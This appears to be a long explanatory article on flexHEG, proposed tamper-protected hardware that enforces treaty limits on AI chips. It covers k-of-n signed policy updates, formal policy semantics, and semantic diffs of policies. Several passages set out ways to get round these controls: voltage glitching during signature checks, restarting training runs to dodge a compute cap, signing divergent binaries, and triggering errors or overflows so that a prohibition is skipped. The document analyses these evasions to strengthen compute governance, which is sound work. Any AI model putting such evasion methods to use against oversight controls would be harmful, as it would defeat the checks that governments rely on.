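# How treaty parties and chip owners can check what a policy pushed to AI chips does

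## What is pushed to a chip and what its signatures prove

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are proposed security hardware for AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run large AI models. Each device would put a small, auditable computer beside an AI chip, seal the two in a tamper-protected case, and use the computer to check or restrict what the chip does. The main intended use is in international agreements. Two governments that distrust each other may both want to limit the size of training runs, but neither will let the other's inspectors read its code. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the hardware as a substitute for the trusted third party that such a deal lacks. The report is the first in a three-part study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. David Dalrymple,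 a co-author, came up with the original concept.

AI changes quickly, so a rule that made sense when a chip left the factory may be useless two years later. The design therefore lets authorised parties send new rules to chips already in use, as digitally signed software. The signatures identify who approved the software, but not what it will do. That has to be worked out separately, partly by people who weren't involved in writing it.

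### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

The small computer, called the guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and the rest of the world, with access to the data and instructions passing in both directions. It would run the policy, the program or set of rules that decides which workloads the chip may run. (The flexHEG reports call this a ruleset.) *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second report in the series, favours placing the processor directly on the data path. It identifies the network interface controller, which connects a server to the wider network, as the most promising component for outsiders to modify. A separate processor is appealing partly because foreign experts could inspect it. It could be small and open source, whereas an AI chip is complicated and full of trade secrets.

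The enclosure surrounds both. If someone cuts into it, sensors such as a conductive mesh in the wall register the damage and the device erases its secret keys. A stricter variant also destroys the AI chip, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses. The enclosure matters for policies because an owner who can reach the electronics can bypass the signature check, so a signature proves something about a chip only if the chip's enclosure has not been defeated. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on ordinary devices, in which the attacker replaces the software and then disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment when the device checks the signature, so that the check can wrongly pass. They also think that nation-states can probably defeat the best enclosures now on the market, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

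An owner could use this hardware to verify claims to another government. For example, the guarantee processor could sign a statement that a certain model took fewer than some number of floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps used to measure training runs) to train, without revealing the exact figure. The owner can still exceed the limit, but then the processor will not produce the statement. Alternatively, the processor could enforce a policy by blocking any workload that breaks it. Petrie and colleagues treat enforcement as optional. The third report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), suggests that a treaty built on verification alone would probably be more stable, because a state that catches its rival cheating can respond at once with its own unrestricted chips. However, enforcement is what creates the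 pushed policy, which a chip must install to keep running normally.

### How much of this exists

FlexHEG is a proposal. The interim report *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) mentions an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. Its builders did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. By April 2025 there was also a prototype that monitors a chip through high-resolution measurements of its power use. For a working version compatible with leading chips, Petrie and Aarne sketch a programme that would cost $10 million to $100 million and lead to deployment in two to four years if integration proves easy. They estimate that if chip makers have to build the parts in, it will take 3.7 to 7.9 years for such chips to displace older ones in frontier development.

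The 2026 literature still treats these mechanisms as hypothetical. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes flexHEG as something that would go mainly into new chips, while older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility survey, covers the related idea of chips that need a periodically renewed licence. It rates a version built on existing commercial security features as near-term, and one that could withstand serious adversaries as still needing research. It also reports no prototype of a scheme in which several signatories approve a training run, and lists key handling and unresponsive signatories among the open questions.

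Related products are appearing, such as OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, which ties a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) to approved machines (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The manifest's public demonstration used synthetic evidence, without real chips.

### One update from draft to chip

Suppose treaty parties agree to lower the limit on the size of training run a chip may join from $10^{26}$ to $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The figures are invented, but the process for putting the new limit on chips follows the reports.

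A programmer first writes the rule as source code, including a line that compares a running total of operations with the limit. A processor cannot execute source code, so a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of machine instructions that people can read only slowly and with special tools. Here the binary is firmware, the low-level software that runs the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie use "firmware updates" and "rule changes" interchangeably, so the new limit can be in the same file as the code that counts operations and the code that determines whose signatures will count for the next update. A party that signs the file to approve the limit also approves everything else in it.

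Petrie and Aarne suggest that changing a parameter file, within a range fixed beforehand, might need fewer signatures than replacing the whole system. The new ceiling could qualify for fewer signatures if the programmers had made it a parameter and $5 \times 10^{25}$ fell inside the range.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for SHA-256, the function the reports use. Changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. A hash can therefore identify a file, but it doesn't show what the file does. The hash of a binary with the agreed ceiling looks as random as the hash of one with a ceiling ten times lower.

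Each approver, meaning a state or bloc whose signature counts towards authorising a policy, holds a private key. The approver uses that key and the hash to compute a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key produced this signature for this hash. In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, the public keys go into the guarantee processor when the manufacturer assembles the device.

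The signed file can then reach the data centre by any channel, including on a drive carried in by a technician if the owner keeps the chips off the internet. The owner loads the file, the guarantee processor checks the signatures, and if there are enough valid ones, the new firmware replaces the old. The design also assumes rollback protection, in which the device stores a version number in secure memory and rejects older versions.

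Outsiders can check which software a chip is running through attestation, a statement signed by the chip's hardware. Without it, a foreign government would have only the owner's word that the update was installed. But attestation just identifies the software, so a government can't use it to learn what the chip is doing unless it knows what that software does.

### The k-of-n check, line by line

Under k-of-n approval, at least k of n named parties must sign an update before it is accepted. Petrie and Aarne give this rule as a short pseudocode function with four inputs: the binary, a list of signatures each labelled with its supposed signer, a table of authorised signers with their public keys, and the number k. The function runs as follows.

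1. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the binary. The binary plays no further part.
2. It creates an empty set, to hold the signers whose signatures turn out to be valid.
3. It goes through the signatures one at a time and skips any whose named signer is missing from the table. A genuine signature from a state outside the table counts for nothing.
4. It skips any signer already in the set, so one approver cannot fill the quorum by signing five times.
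5. It looks up the signer's public key and tests the signature against the hash. If the test succeeds, the signer joins the set. If it fails, the function simply moves on.
6. Once the set holds k signers it returns "true", and the processor may install the update. If the list runs out first, it returns "false".

In symbols, let $b$ be the binary, $H$ the hash function, $A$ the table of $n$ authorised signers, $S$ the list of signatures, and $pk_i$ the public key of signer $i$. For any k of at least 1, the function accepts exactly when

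$$\left|\{\, i \in A : \text{some } (i,\sigma) \in S \text{ has } \mathrm{Verify}(pk_i, H(b), \sigma) = 1 \,\}\right| \ge k.$$

The binary appears in this condition only as $H(b)$. The condition has no term for the source text, the previous policy or what the parties agreed. It also omits the update's version number and lifetime, so another part of the firmware has to check them.

Suppose there are five approvers, A to E, and k is three. A file arrives with two signatures from A and one each from B, C and an outsider, F. The function counts A once, ignores F, and accepts the file because A, B and C make three. D and E may have studied the binary and refused to sign it, or they may never have heard of it. The chip cannot distinguish these cases because the function has no input for an objection.

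A, B and C are not permanently fixed either. Petrie and Aarne note that an update can change the authorisation logic or the list of signers. Three signatures could install firmware that requires only two for later updates, or that removes E's key. Such a change may be legitimate, for example when an alliance gains a member, but it is in the same file as the rest of the update.

Even the narrow statement "A approved this file" rests on an assumption, because the check establishes only that somebody used A's key. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026), which builds a licensing scheme on flexHEG-style hardware, states that whoever holds the signing key the hardware trusts is the governing authority. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues list a stolen key, a deleted key and a faulty update among the failure modes that still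 need work. Anyone can show that an approver signed something by producing the signature, but Petrie and Aarne think that proving an approver did not sign would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the key.

### Expiry, and what it costs to refuse

A chip owner who distrusts an update might leave it uninstalled. This works if the hardware only verifies claims, because the chips keep running and other parties can see the old version in the owner's attestations and draw their own conclusions. But it would defeat the purpose of hardware that enforces a policy, since anyone who disliked a new restriction could stay on the old software forever.

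The reports describe two ways to close the gap. In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, each update has a stated lifetime, for example three months, which a clock on the device tracks. If the owner hasn't installed a newer update by the time it expires, the chip locks down or, in some versions of the design, falls back to a stricter baseline policy. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, the chip instead needs a new licence at intervals. Each licence sets a minimum firmware version, and the chip stops if its firmware is older than that or if it goes too long without a new licence. For timekeeping, Petrie and Aarne consider a secure clock or a counter of processor cycles, and note that with a counter, an owner could save up allowed cycles by leaving chips idle.

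Anyone who refuses a new policy therefore has only until the current one expires before the chips stop or lose much of their use. If a policy with a three-month lifetime expires on 1 April and its successor appears on 20 March, everyone with doubts has twelve days to resolve them. Had the successor come out in January, they would have had most of the quarter. Aarne and Petrie would start with lifetimes of perhaps one month, so that approvers can patch early bugs quickly. That is sensible security practice, but it also means that nobody can count on more than a month to study a replacement. The same report proposes letting some fraction of the approvers extend the current policy when negotiations stall, which relieves the pressure but also makes secret extensions possible.

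The 2024 interim report already raises the worry that owners could have to install arbitrarily restrictive rules, and it offers the quorum of signers as one remedy. Dalrymple's original concept went further and had the policy itself limit future policies, so that no later update could, for instance, make chips report back to an authority. Petrie and colleagues judge this most likely infeasible, at least for early versions, because it would require a formal language for rules, exact definitions of notions like "backdoor" in that language, and a permanent bottom layer of firmware that was right the first time. They add that those with the power to set the rules might not choose to bind themselves anyway. If the chip doesn't enforce limits on future policies, any check of an update beyond verifying its signatures has to happen before the owner installs it.

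### Who signs and who lives with the result

Approvers are in the best position to do that screening because they can withhold their signatures until they are satisfied. Whether a single approver can block a policy this way depends on k, the number of signatures required. In Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, every approver must sign, so each has a veto. If k is lower, a policy can go ahead without a doubter's signature as long as k others sign.

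A treaty counterparty is any party to the agreement that is subject to a policy written wholly or partly by others. This includes an approver reviewing a rival's draft and a small state that joined the treaty but holds no key. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one collective approver, to give them a stake. Each member would help decide one signature, but its data centres could still end up running a policy it had argued against, and the signatures on that update would then record what other governments thought.

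The chip owner is the company or body that owns and operates the chips. It usually has no vote, although Aarne and Petrie can imagine a large multinational bargaining for one. It stands to lose the most, and soonest, when a policy goes wrong, but it also receives the binary before the chip does. Petrie and colleagues write in the interim report that updates "could be compiled from open source code by the chip owner". Owners could then check the binary without relying on anyone's goodwill, provided that compiling the code produces exactly the file that the approvers signed, which ordinary compilation often fails to do.

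### Four questions that a signature leaves open

Return to the treaty that lowers the ceiling to $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and assume that every signature on the update is genuine.

A policy can contain the agreed training limit and still not match what the parties agreed. Under a rule of "no training run above the ceiling", a developer could stop at the limit, save the model and start a "new" run from the saved copy. Petrie and Aarne discuss this case for a limit of $10^{26}$. If the policy makes chips wait three months before using outside data, reaching $10^{27}$ by restarts takes at least thirty months. Without this delay, the developer can begin the next run at once.

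A new policy file may change more than the ceiling the negotiators discussed. It may also revise how operations are counted or change the list of signers for the next update. The signature check treats a file with one altered line the same as a file with a thousand altered lines.

The signatures cover the hash of a binary, so they don't prove that the binary was compiled from the published source. Even if the approvers' experts read every line of that source and found no faults, whoever controlled the machine that compiled it could have used different source or a compiler that inserts extra code.

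Valid signatures don't prove that every chip received the same binary. Three approvers out of five could sign two binaries, one with the agreed ceiling for general release and another with a higher ceiling for domestic data centres. Each chip would find three valid signatures on the file it received and install it.

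## Fixing what a policy means with a formal semantics

Before treaty parties can judge whether a policy matches their agreement, they have to know what the policy does, and two competent programmers can read the same policy differently. A formal semantics is a mathematical definition that gives every policy in a language exactly one meaning. It treats the policy as a function. The inputs are the facts that the guarantee processor measures or reads, such as a count of operations or a licence file, and the output is a decision. If $F$ is the set of all combinations of facts that could arise, the meaning of a policy $P$ is

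$$[\![P]\!] : F \to \{\text{allow}, \text{refuse}\}.$$

The function has to return a decision for every member of $F$, including combinations the drafters didn't think of. Without such a definition, a policy means whatever the program that runs it does. If two governments each wrote a program to run the same policy, and the programs returned different decisions for the same workload, neither government could show that the other's program was wrong.

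### An invented policy with two readings

Suppose that before the parties lower their ceiling, the chips run the following policy, invented here for illustration: "Refuse a workload whose tally exceeds $10^{26}$ floating-point operations unless it holds a valid licence." Let $T$ be the workload's tally, and let $L$ be true if the workload holds a valid licence. Then

$$\text{refuse} \iff T > 10^{26} \,\land\, \lnot L,$$

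where $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". The formula makes it clear that a workload at exactly $10^{26}$ may continue. It doesn't define $L$, though, and the English sentence allows at least two definitions. Say the licence runs from day $a$ to day $b$, the workload started on day $s$, and today is day $t$. The policy could be either of these:

$$R_1:\; T > 10^{26} \land \lnot(a \le s \le b) \qquad\qquad R_2:\; T > 10^{26} \land \lnot(a \le t \le b)$$

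Under $R_1$ the licence must be valid when the run starts, and under $R_2$ it must be valid at the moment of the check. For example, a licence might run from 1 January to 30 June, and a training run might start on 1 June and pass $10^{26}$ on 10 July. $R_1$ would let the run finish, while $R_2$ would stop it after almost six weeks of computing. The developer would argue for $R_1$ and a rival government for $R_2$, and both could quote the treaty to support their reading.

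The word "unless" causes trouble as well. Halpern and Weissman, in *Using First-Order Logic to Reason about Policies*, discuss the rule "only librarians may edit the on-line catalog". It might only forbid everyone else from editing, or it might also give librarians permission. The first reading takes one formula and the second takes two:

$$\forall x\,(\lnot\text{Librarian}(x) \Rightarrow \lnot\text{Permitted}(x, \text{edit}))$$
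$$\forall x\,(\text{Librarian}(x) \Rightarrow \text{Permitted}(x, \text{edit}))$$

Similarly, a compute licence might only lift the compute limit, or it might be a positive permission that can conflict with other prohibitions. The difference matters once the policy has a second rule, such as one that refuses all workloads on chips with an overdue inspection.

Halpern and Weissman count an action as permitted only if the known facts and the policy together logically imply that it is. If the facts don't include whether Alice is a librarian, neither formula applies to her, so her edit is neither permitted nor forbidden. That result is acceptable in a library but not on a chip, which has to either run the workload or not.

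### Languages with and without a definition

Companies faced this problem long before anyone proposed governing AI chips, in software that decides which employees may open which files. XACML, a widely used standard language for such rules, was released with its behaviour described in prose. Mejri and Yahyaoui (2016), in *A Rewriting System for the Assessment of XACML Policies Similarity*, point out that it has no formal semantics, including for its combining algorithms, which resolve conflicts between rules. Anyone who wants to prove something about an XACML policy must therefore first choose a mathematical interpretation of the prose, and the proof holds only for that interpretation.

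*A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (Margheri, Masi and colleagues, 2016) presents FACPL, a language that borrows much of XACML's structure and adds a full mathematical definition. In the paper's running example, a pharmacist in one European country requests a patient's prescription from another, where a computer checks the request against the patient's consent. A FACPL policy returns one of four decisions: permit, deny, "not applicable" if no rule covers the request, or "indeterminate" if something went wrong during evaluation. Whoever writes the policy also chooses how the system should act on the last two.

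Cedar, an open-source language that Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed and uses in its own products, has only two outcomes. A Cedar policy is a collection of "permit" and "forbid" rules (in Cedar's own vocabulary each rule is a policy). Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, define the decision as a function of the rules, the request, and the stored data about users and resources. If $S$ is the set of rules whose conditions come out true, then

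$$\text{Allow} \iff S \text{ contains no forbid rule and at least one permit rule},$$

and in every other case the answer is Deny. AWS built Cedar to control access to things like documents, and nobody has proposed it as the language for AI chips. But the worked policy has a natural shape in it: one rule that permits every workload, and another that forbids those above the ceiling unless they hold a licence.

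### Cases that the definition has to cover

Rules often conflict. Mejri and Yahyaoui use a sample policy with two rules about a file. The first bars Alice and Bob from writing to it, and the second lets anyone do anything with it. XACML's "first applicable" algorithm follows the first rule that applies, so Alice can't write to the file. She could if someone swapped the rules or picked an algorithm in which permission overrides denial. In Cedar, the order has no effect and a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule. That suits a treaty, since nobody can cancel a restriction by adding a permissive rule elsewhere in the policy. It also means that a licensed workload on a chip with an overdue inspection would stop unless the author wrote an exception into the inspection rule.

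Missing data is more dangerous because it can reverse a policy without anyone noticing. The website One Cloud Please describes a Cedar rule that forbids connections to an administrative endpoint unless a field called "viaAdminNetwork" is true. When a call came from outside the admin network, the surrounding software left the field out instead of setting it to false. Looking up a missing field is an error, and Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error, a behavior its documentation calls "skip on error" and lists as one of the language's three basic properties. Cedar therefore skipped the prohibition and allowed the connection under a general permit rule.

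The worked policy could fail in the same way. If licensed workloads come with a licence record and unlicensed ones don't, a carelessly written rule would try to read the missing record, fail, and be skipped, so the unlicensed run above $10^{26}$ would go ahead. Cedar's validator can catch this mistake by checking a policy against a description of the expected data before anyone uses the policy. If the description marks the licence record as optional, the validator rejects a rule that reads the record without first testing whether it exists. The guarantee holds only if the real data fit the description. A policy can also have a precise meaning that nobody wanted, as in the One Cloud Please case, where the evaluator behaved exactly as defined.

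If a chip refuses a workload after an error, a bug in the counting code could halt a data centre that has broken no rule. If the chip allows the workload, an owner who wants to evade the ceiling has a reason to cause errors. FACPL makes this choice an explicit setting, with a "deny-biased" and a "permit-biased" option. Approvers and chip owners would probably want different settings, which is a good reason to include the choice in the text they negotiate.

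A limit of $10^{26}$ operations is too large to write as a number in Cedar. Cedar stores whole numbers in 64 bits, so they go up to about $9.2 \times 10^{18}$. Its decimal type has four digits after the point and, according to the Cedar reference pages, stops just above $9.2 \times 10^{14}$. A policy author would therefore have to count in larger units. In units of $10^{18}$ operations, the limit becomes 100,000,000. A workload of 100,000,000.4 units is over that limit, but it passes if the counting code rounds down to a whole number.

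Overflow can cause a worse failure. A 64-bit counter that holds no negative numbers can reach about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, and a chip performing $10^{15}$ operations a second reaches that in roughly five hours. In C, the counter then restarts from zero, so the tally would never come near the ceiling. In Cedar, overflow is an error, as an example in Context7's copy of the documentation shows, and Cedar ignores a forbid rule that hits the error. Petrie and Aarne's design reserves 12 bytes for each count, enough for about $7.9 \times 10^{28}$.

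The parties have to specify exactly when a policy expires, since 30 June ends twelve hours earlier in Beijing than in Washington. Cedar rejects times of day without a time zone, as well as leap seconds, so an author can't leave those points vague by accident. A guarantee processor that counts cycles instead of reading a clock has no calendar, so its designers would need to define expiry another way. The parties also have to fix how often the chip repeats the check, since every workload starts with a tally of zero and would pass a check made only at the start. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing $10^{15}$ operations a second, adds $3.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations in an hour, so with hourly checks a run could exceed the ceiling by about 0.36%.

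### The tally depends on how the chips count

All of this takes $T$ as given, but software has to produce it. Petrie and Aarne show how easily two reasonable methods can disagree. Chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B. B performs another 1,000 and sends its result back, labelled with a total of 3,000. If A keeps a single running total, it adds the incoming 3,000 to its 2,000 and reports 5,000. The true figure is 3,000, because B's total already includes A's 2,000 operations.

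With a cap of 4,000, the policy would refuse this workload under the first method of counting and allow it under the second, even though the formula is the same. The percentage error can also grow. If the two chips kept exchanging messages without doing any more work, the totals would continue 8,000, 13,000, 21,000 and so on, passing $10^{26}$ after a little over a hundred more messages.

Petrie and Aarne's solution is for each guarantee processor to keep a separate entry $n_i$ for every chip $i$ that could have influenced its data. When a message arrives with the sender's entries $n'_i$, the processor keeps the larger figure for each chip and then adds up:

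$$n_i \leftarrow \max(n_i, n'_i), \qquad T = \sum_i n_i.$$

A now has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the right answer. For a cluster with a million sources, the log would take up roughly 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the gigabytes that chips normally exchange.

Even this method involves choices that a negotiator might dispute. It counts everything a chip has done since it was last switched on, so once the chip sends the workload some data, its full count is included even if it spent most of that time on other work. But Petrie and Aarne note that the method can miss work towards messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at generating training examples. The local count could come from the chip's performance counters, an inspection of the code it executes, or an estimate based on power use, and there is no reason to expect the three to match exactly.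 A treaty limit of "$10^{26}$ operations" is not definite without a counting procedure, so the policy's definition has to include one or at least refer to one that the parties have fixed elsewhere.

### Testing Cedar's code against its definition

A mathematical definition doesn't run on a chip, so programmers still have to write an engine, the program that evaluates policies, and it may depart from the definition. Among the languages discussed here, Cedar has the best-documented attempt to deal with this problem. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how AWS wrote the core of the language twice, first as a formal model in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and 

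once as production code in Rust, a conventional language chosen for speed and ease of maintenance. The model has 1,673 lines and the production code 15,693. The difference is useful to a treaty party because a small team of foreign experts could plausibly read the whole model.

The developers then wrote 5,714 lines of proofs about the model. These establish, for instance, that a satisfied forbid rule always leads to a denial, that the order of the rules doesn't affect the result, and that evaluation always ends. While writing the proofs, they found four bugs in the validator, one of which made it run forever on certain inputs.

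The proofs cover only the model. To check the production code against it, AWS uses differential random testing, which feeds the same random inputs to both programs and compares their answers. Completely random inputs would be mostly nonsense, so a generator first creates a description of some data, then data that fit it, and then policies and requests that refer to those data. In 2024 each test ran for six hours a day, and most tried millions of inputs. By then, these tests and some tests of the production code alone had found 21 bugs.

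Ten of the 21 were disagreements between the model and the production code. For example, the two measured the length of a piece of text differently, and AWS dropped that feature after deciding it confused people more than it helped. The production code also accepted internet addresses containing octal numbers, which the model rejected. In another case, the model wrongly rejected a valid address. These ten differences arose among programmers on a single project who were trying to build the same language, so engines written separately by rival governments would presumably differ more.

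The tests also missed some bugs. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine, including a mistake in how the production code evaluated "in", the operator that checks whether a user belongs to a group. The generator had never produced an input that triggered the bug. At one stage, 35.5% of the conditions from one generator were just the word "true" or "false", which exercises very little of the code. A new generator cut the share to 9.7%.

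AWS has since increased the volume to about 100 million comparisons a night (Pant 2026, *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*), and it does not ship a version unless the two programs agree. This is strong evidence against honest mistakes in the parts of the language that the generators reach, but much weaker evidence against sabotage. If a programmer made the production code accept one secret 64-bit licence number, tests making 100 million purely random guesses a night would take around 500 million years on average to find it. Tools that track which parts of the code have run can find simple traps far sooner, but they would probably miss a trap that compares a hash of the number.

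The gap would disappear if the chip ran code compiled directly from the verified model. AWS considered this for Cedar and decided against it, because few programmers know Lean, the generated C code would be hard to debug, and a bug in Lean's compiler could introduce security holes. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes another AWS engine, which was built in roughly this way. Its developers wrote it in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and translated it into Java. They still had to make sure that their definition matched the behaviour customers relied on, and eventually compared it with $10^{15}$ samples from real use. New governance chips would have no such history to compare with. But they would run a much smaller program than a cloud service does, and it would change less often, so AWS's reasons for choosing Rust seem weaker for a guarantee processor.

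### From treaty text to formula

Even if the definition is complete and the code follows it perfectly, the parties still have to decide whether the formula matches what they agreed to, a question they can't settle with a proof. Pant gives the example of a compression library that an AI system rewrote in Lean. The plain-language requirement was that decompressing compressed data should return the original, but the theorem covers only data smaller than one gibibyte. A user of the library may never notice that condition. In a chip policy, a similar condition on workload size could be a loophole, and the proof would still be valid.

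A related problem is that developers can leave important properties out of the specification. The blog jmason.ie (2026) quotes an account of an attempt to break the same Lean compression library. The testers found two bugs, both outside the proofs. One was in the supporting software that the proofs assumed to be correct. The other let an attacker make the program unavailable, and the developers had never specified that this should be impossible.

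Legal text can often be translated into logic. Halpern and Weissman collected rules from libraries of all sizes, up to the Library of Congress, and were able to express them in a restricted form of logic. They did the same with substantial parts of the American rules on medical privacy and Social Security. For some of the library rules, they had to write a separate version for each interpretation. A translator can discover that a sentence has two meanings, but whoever has authority over the rule has to choose between them. That could be awkward in a treaty, because diplomats sometimes settle on a vague phrase when they can't agree on a precise one, and writing an exact formula would reopen the argument.

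Language models can now write a first draft of a policy. Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on access rules for Amazon's cloud. In the first experiment, they gave it 100 lists of between 35 and 180 requests, each request marked as allowed or denied, and asked for a policy to fit each list. Every policy was syntactically valid, but on average only 83.82% of the requests got the right decision, even though the prompt included the right decision for every request.

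The next experiment was closer to translating a treaty. Vatsa and colleagues took 47 existing policies, 40 of them from AWS user forums, and had a software engineer describe each one loosely in English. GPT-4 then wrote a policy from each description. In most cases the new policy and the original were "incomparable", meaning each allowed some requests the other refused. When the engineer described the policies in a structured notation similar to a database query, GPT-4 did much better and produced a more precise policy in most cases.

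GPT-4 came out in 2023, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes on the lists. But Vatsa and colleagues found that the policies generated from loose descriptions were too broad because the descriptions were imprecise. A better model might guess the author's intention correctly more often, but it would still have to guess. The structured notation helped because a person had already removed most of the ambiguity while writing it, and treaty parties would most need to do that work themselves.

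Pant advises checking what a formal specification means before anyone writes code from it, either by having a person review it or by trying it on concrete inputs. For the worked policy, the inputs would include a licence that lapses halfway through a run, a workload with no licence record, and a tally of exactly $10^{26}$. The negotiators would have to write down the expected decision for each case before seeing what the formula returns.

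## Comparing a new policy with the one it replaces

An approver that has already accepted one policy mostly needs to know what the next one changes. Programmers usually start with a text diff, which lists the lines added, removed or altered. With policies, this can mislead an approver about how much the decisions change, because a rewrite can alter every line without changing any decision, and a single new line can change most decisions.

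In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) tested how well people read such changes. They showed 41 graduate students and software engineers two versions of an Amazon cloud policy and asked which storage paths had become accessible and which had stopped being accessible. The versions differed in wording but allowed the same requests, so the right answer to both questions was "none". Only 18 people answered the first question correctly, and only 16 the second. When they were given summaries of the real differences, those numbers rose to 39 and 38. Everyone had already worked through the same policies once by then, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

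A text diff also misses changes made outside the policy. Cutler and colleagues describe a programmer who merges two Cedar rules, each permitting one action on a code repository, into one rule that lists both actions. The old and new versions are equivalent until somebody edits the schema (the description of the expected data) to make a third action a member of one of the listed actions. The merged rule then permits the third action and the separate rules don't, although nobody has edited either version. An AI chip's policy could change in the same way if someone revised the definition of "cluster" in another file.

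### A second version of the worked policy

The worked policy refuses a workload above $10^{26}$ operations unless it holds a valid licence. Suppose the treaty parties receive a draft to replace it, which reads: "Refuse a workload whose tally exceeds $10^{26}$ floating-point operations if it has no valid licence and runs on a cluster of more than 512 chips. Refuse every workload while the chip's clock is unsynchronised." A covering note describes the change as "adds a small-cluster exemption".

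Let $F$ mean that the tally exceeds the cap, $L$ that the workload has a valid licence, $C$ that the cluster has more than 512 chips, and $K$ that the clock is unsynchronised. With $\lor$ for "or", the two versions refuse a workload under these conditions:

$$V_1 = F \land \lnot L \qquad\qquad V_2 = (F \land \lnot L \land C) \lor K$$

A semantic diff compares policies by the cases they decide differently, and two formulas capture all of those cases:

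$$\text{newly refused: } \lnot V_1 \land V_2 \qquad\qquad \text{newly allowed: } V_1 \land \lnot V_2$$

The reviewer gives each formula to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. Roughly, the solver treats each comparison, such as "the tally is above $10^{26}$", as a yes-or-no unknown and picks answers that fit the formula's logical structure. A separate arithmetic component then looks for numbers that fit those answers. If the answers require a tally both above $10^{26}$ and below $5 \times 10^{25}$, no such number exists, so the solver rules out that combination and tries another. It stops when it has found values or ruled out every combination.

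Here the "newly allowed" formula simplifies to $F \land \lnot L \land \lnot C \land \lnot K$. The solver might return an unlicensed workload on 512 chips, with a synchronised clock and a tally of $10^{26}+1$. The "newly refused" formula simplifies to $K \land (\lnot F \lor L)$. For this one, the solver might return a single chip that has done no work and whose clock has drifted.

Four yes-or-no conditions make 16 combinations, few enough to check by hand. The table gives the old decision followed by the new one.

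| | Clock fine, up to 512 chips | Clock fine, over 512 chips | Clock off, up to 512 chips | Clock off, over 512 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the cap, no licence (1 combination per cell) | refuse → **allow** | refuse → refuse | refuse → refuse | refuse → refuse |
| Under the cap, or licensed, or both (3 combinations per cell) | allow → allow | allow → allow | allow → **refuse** | allow → **refuse** |

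Version 1 refuses 4 of the 16 combinations. Version 2, the draft, refuses 9, because it adds six refusals and allows one combination that version 1 refused. The covering note accurately describes the newly allowed combination but omits the six new refusals. An approver who relied on the note would expect a looser policy but would sign a stricter one, under which a clock fault can stop a developer from using a data centre even when all its licences are in order.

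The drafter may have included the clock sentence because a chip without a synchronised clock can't check whether a licence has expired. But the date matters only for workloads above the cap, so the sentence could say "refuse every workload above the cap while the clock is unsynchronised". That would cut the newly refused combinations from six to two, both licensed workloads above the cap. The reviewer can run the same two queries on the amended draft before replying.

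### Reading the solver's answer

The reviewer can confirm a counterexample by running both policies on the values that the solver returned and checking that they disagree, so it doesn't matter who wrote the solver. A counterexample shows that the policies differ, but reveals little about how far the difference extends. The solver can produce more examples if the reviewer adds a condition excluding those already found, but the overall pattern can be hard to work out even from a long list. In one experiment, Vatsa and colleagues had a solver list 1,000 allowed requests for each of 41 policies and asked a language model to describe the pattern. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the description covers exactly the allowed requests, the average score was 0.322.

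Some counterexamples describe situations that can't occur. Cutler and colleagues show that a naive translation of Cedar lets the solver produce data in which two teams each belong to the other. Cedar's translator rules this out by adding conditions about the particular users and groups that a policy mentions. For the worked policy, an impossible case might be a cluster with zero chips.

"Unsatisfiable" means that the solver has proved that no values make the formula true. If version 2 had no clock sentence, the "newly refused" query would be unsatisfiable, and the reviewer would know that version 2 refuses nothing that version 1 allows, for any tally and any number of chips. No amount of testing could establish that. If both queries are unsatisfiable, the policies are equivalent. The reviewer has to trust the solver, but some solvers can write out their proof for a much smaller program to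 check, and each party can run its own choice of solver.

The proof covers only what is in the formulas. For Cedar, Cutler and colleagues prove that an unsatisfiable answer means the two policies agree on all well-formed data that fit the schema. A chip policy takes the tally of operations as an input, so the proof does not cover the code that counts them. If an update left the worked policy unchanged but made the code count every operation twice, both queries would still be unsatisfiable, but the real cap would fall to $5 \times 10^{25}$.

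The solver sometimes stops without an answer, which leaves the comparison unresolved. This happens more often with more expressive policy languages, and no method can work for all general-purpose programs.

### Whether the exemption matters in practice

A logical difference may take years to have any effect. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, performs at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. For 512 of them starting from zero, the time to reach the cap is

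$$\frac{10^{26}}{512 \times 10^{15}} \approx 1.95 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds} \approx 6.2 \text{ years}.$$

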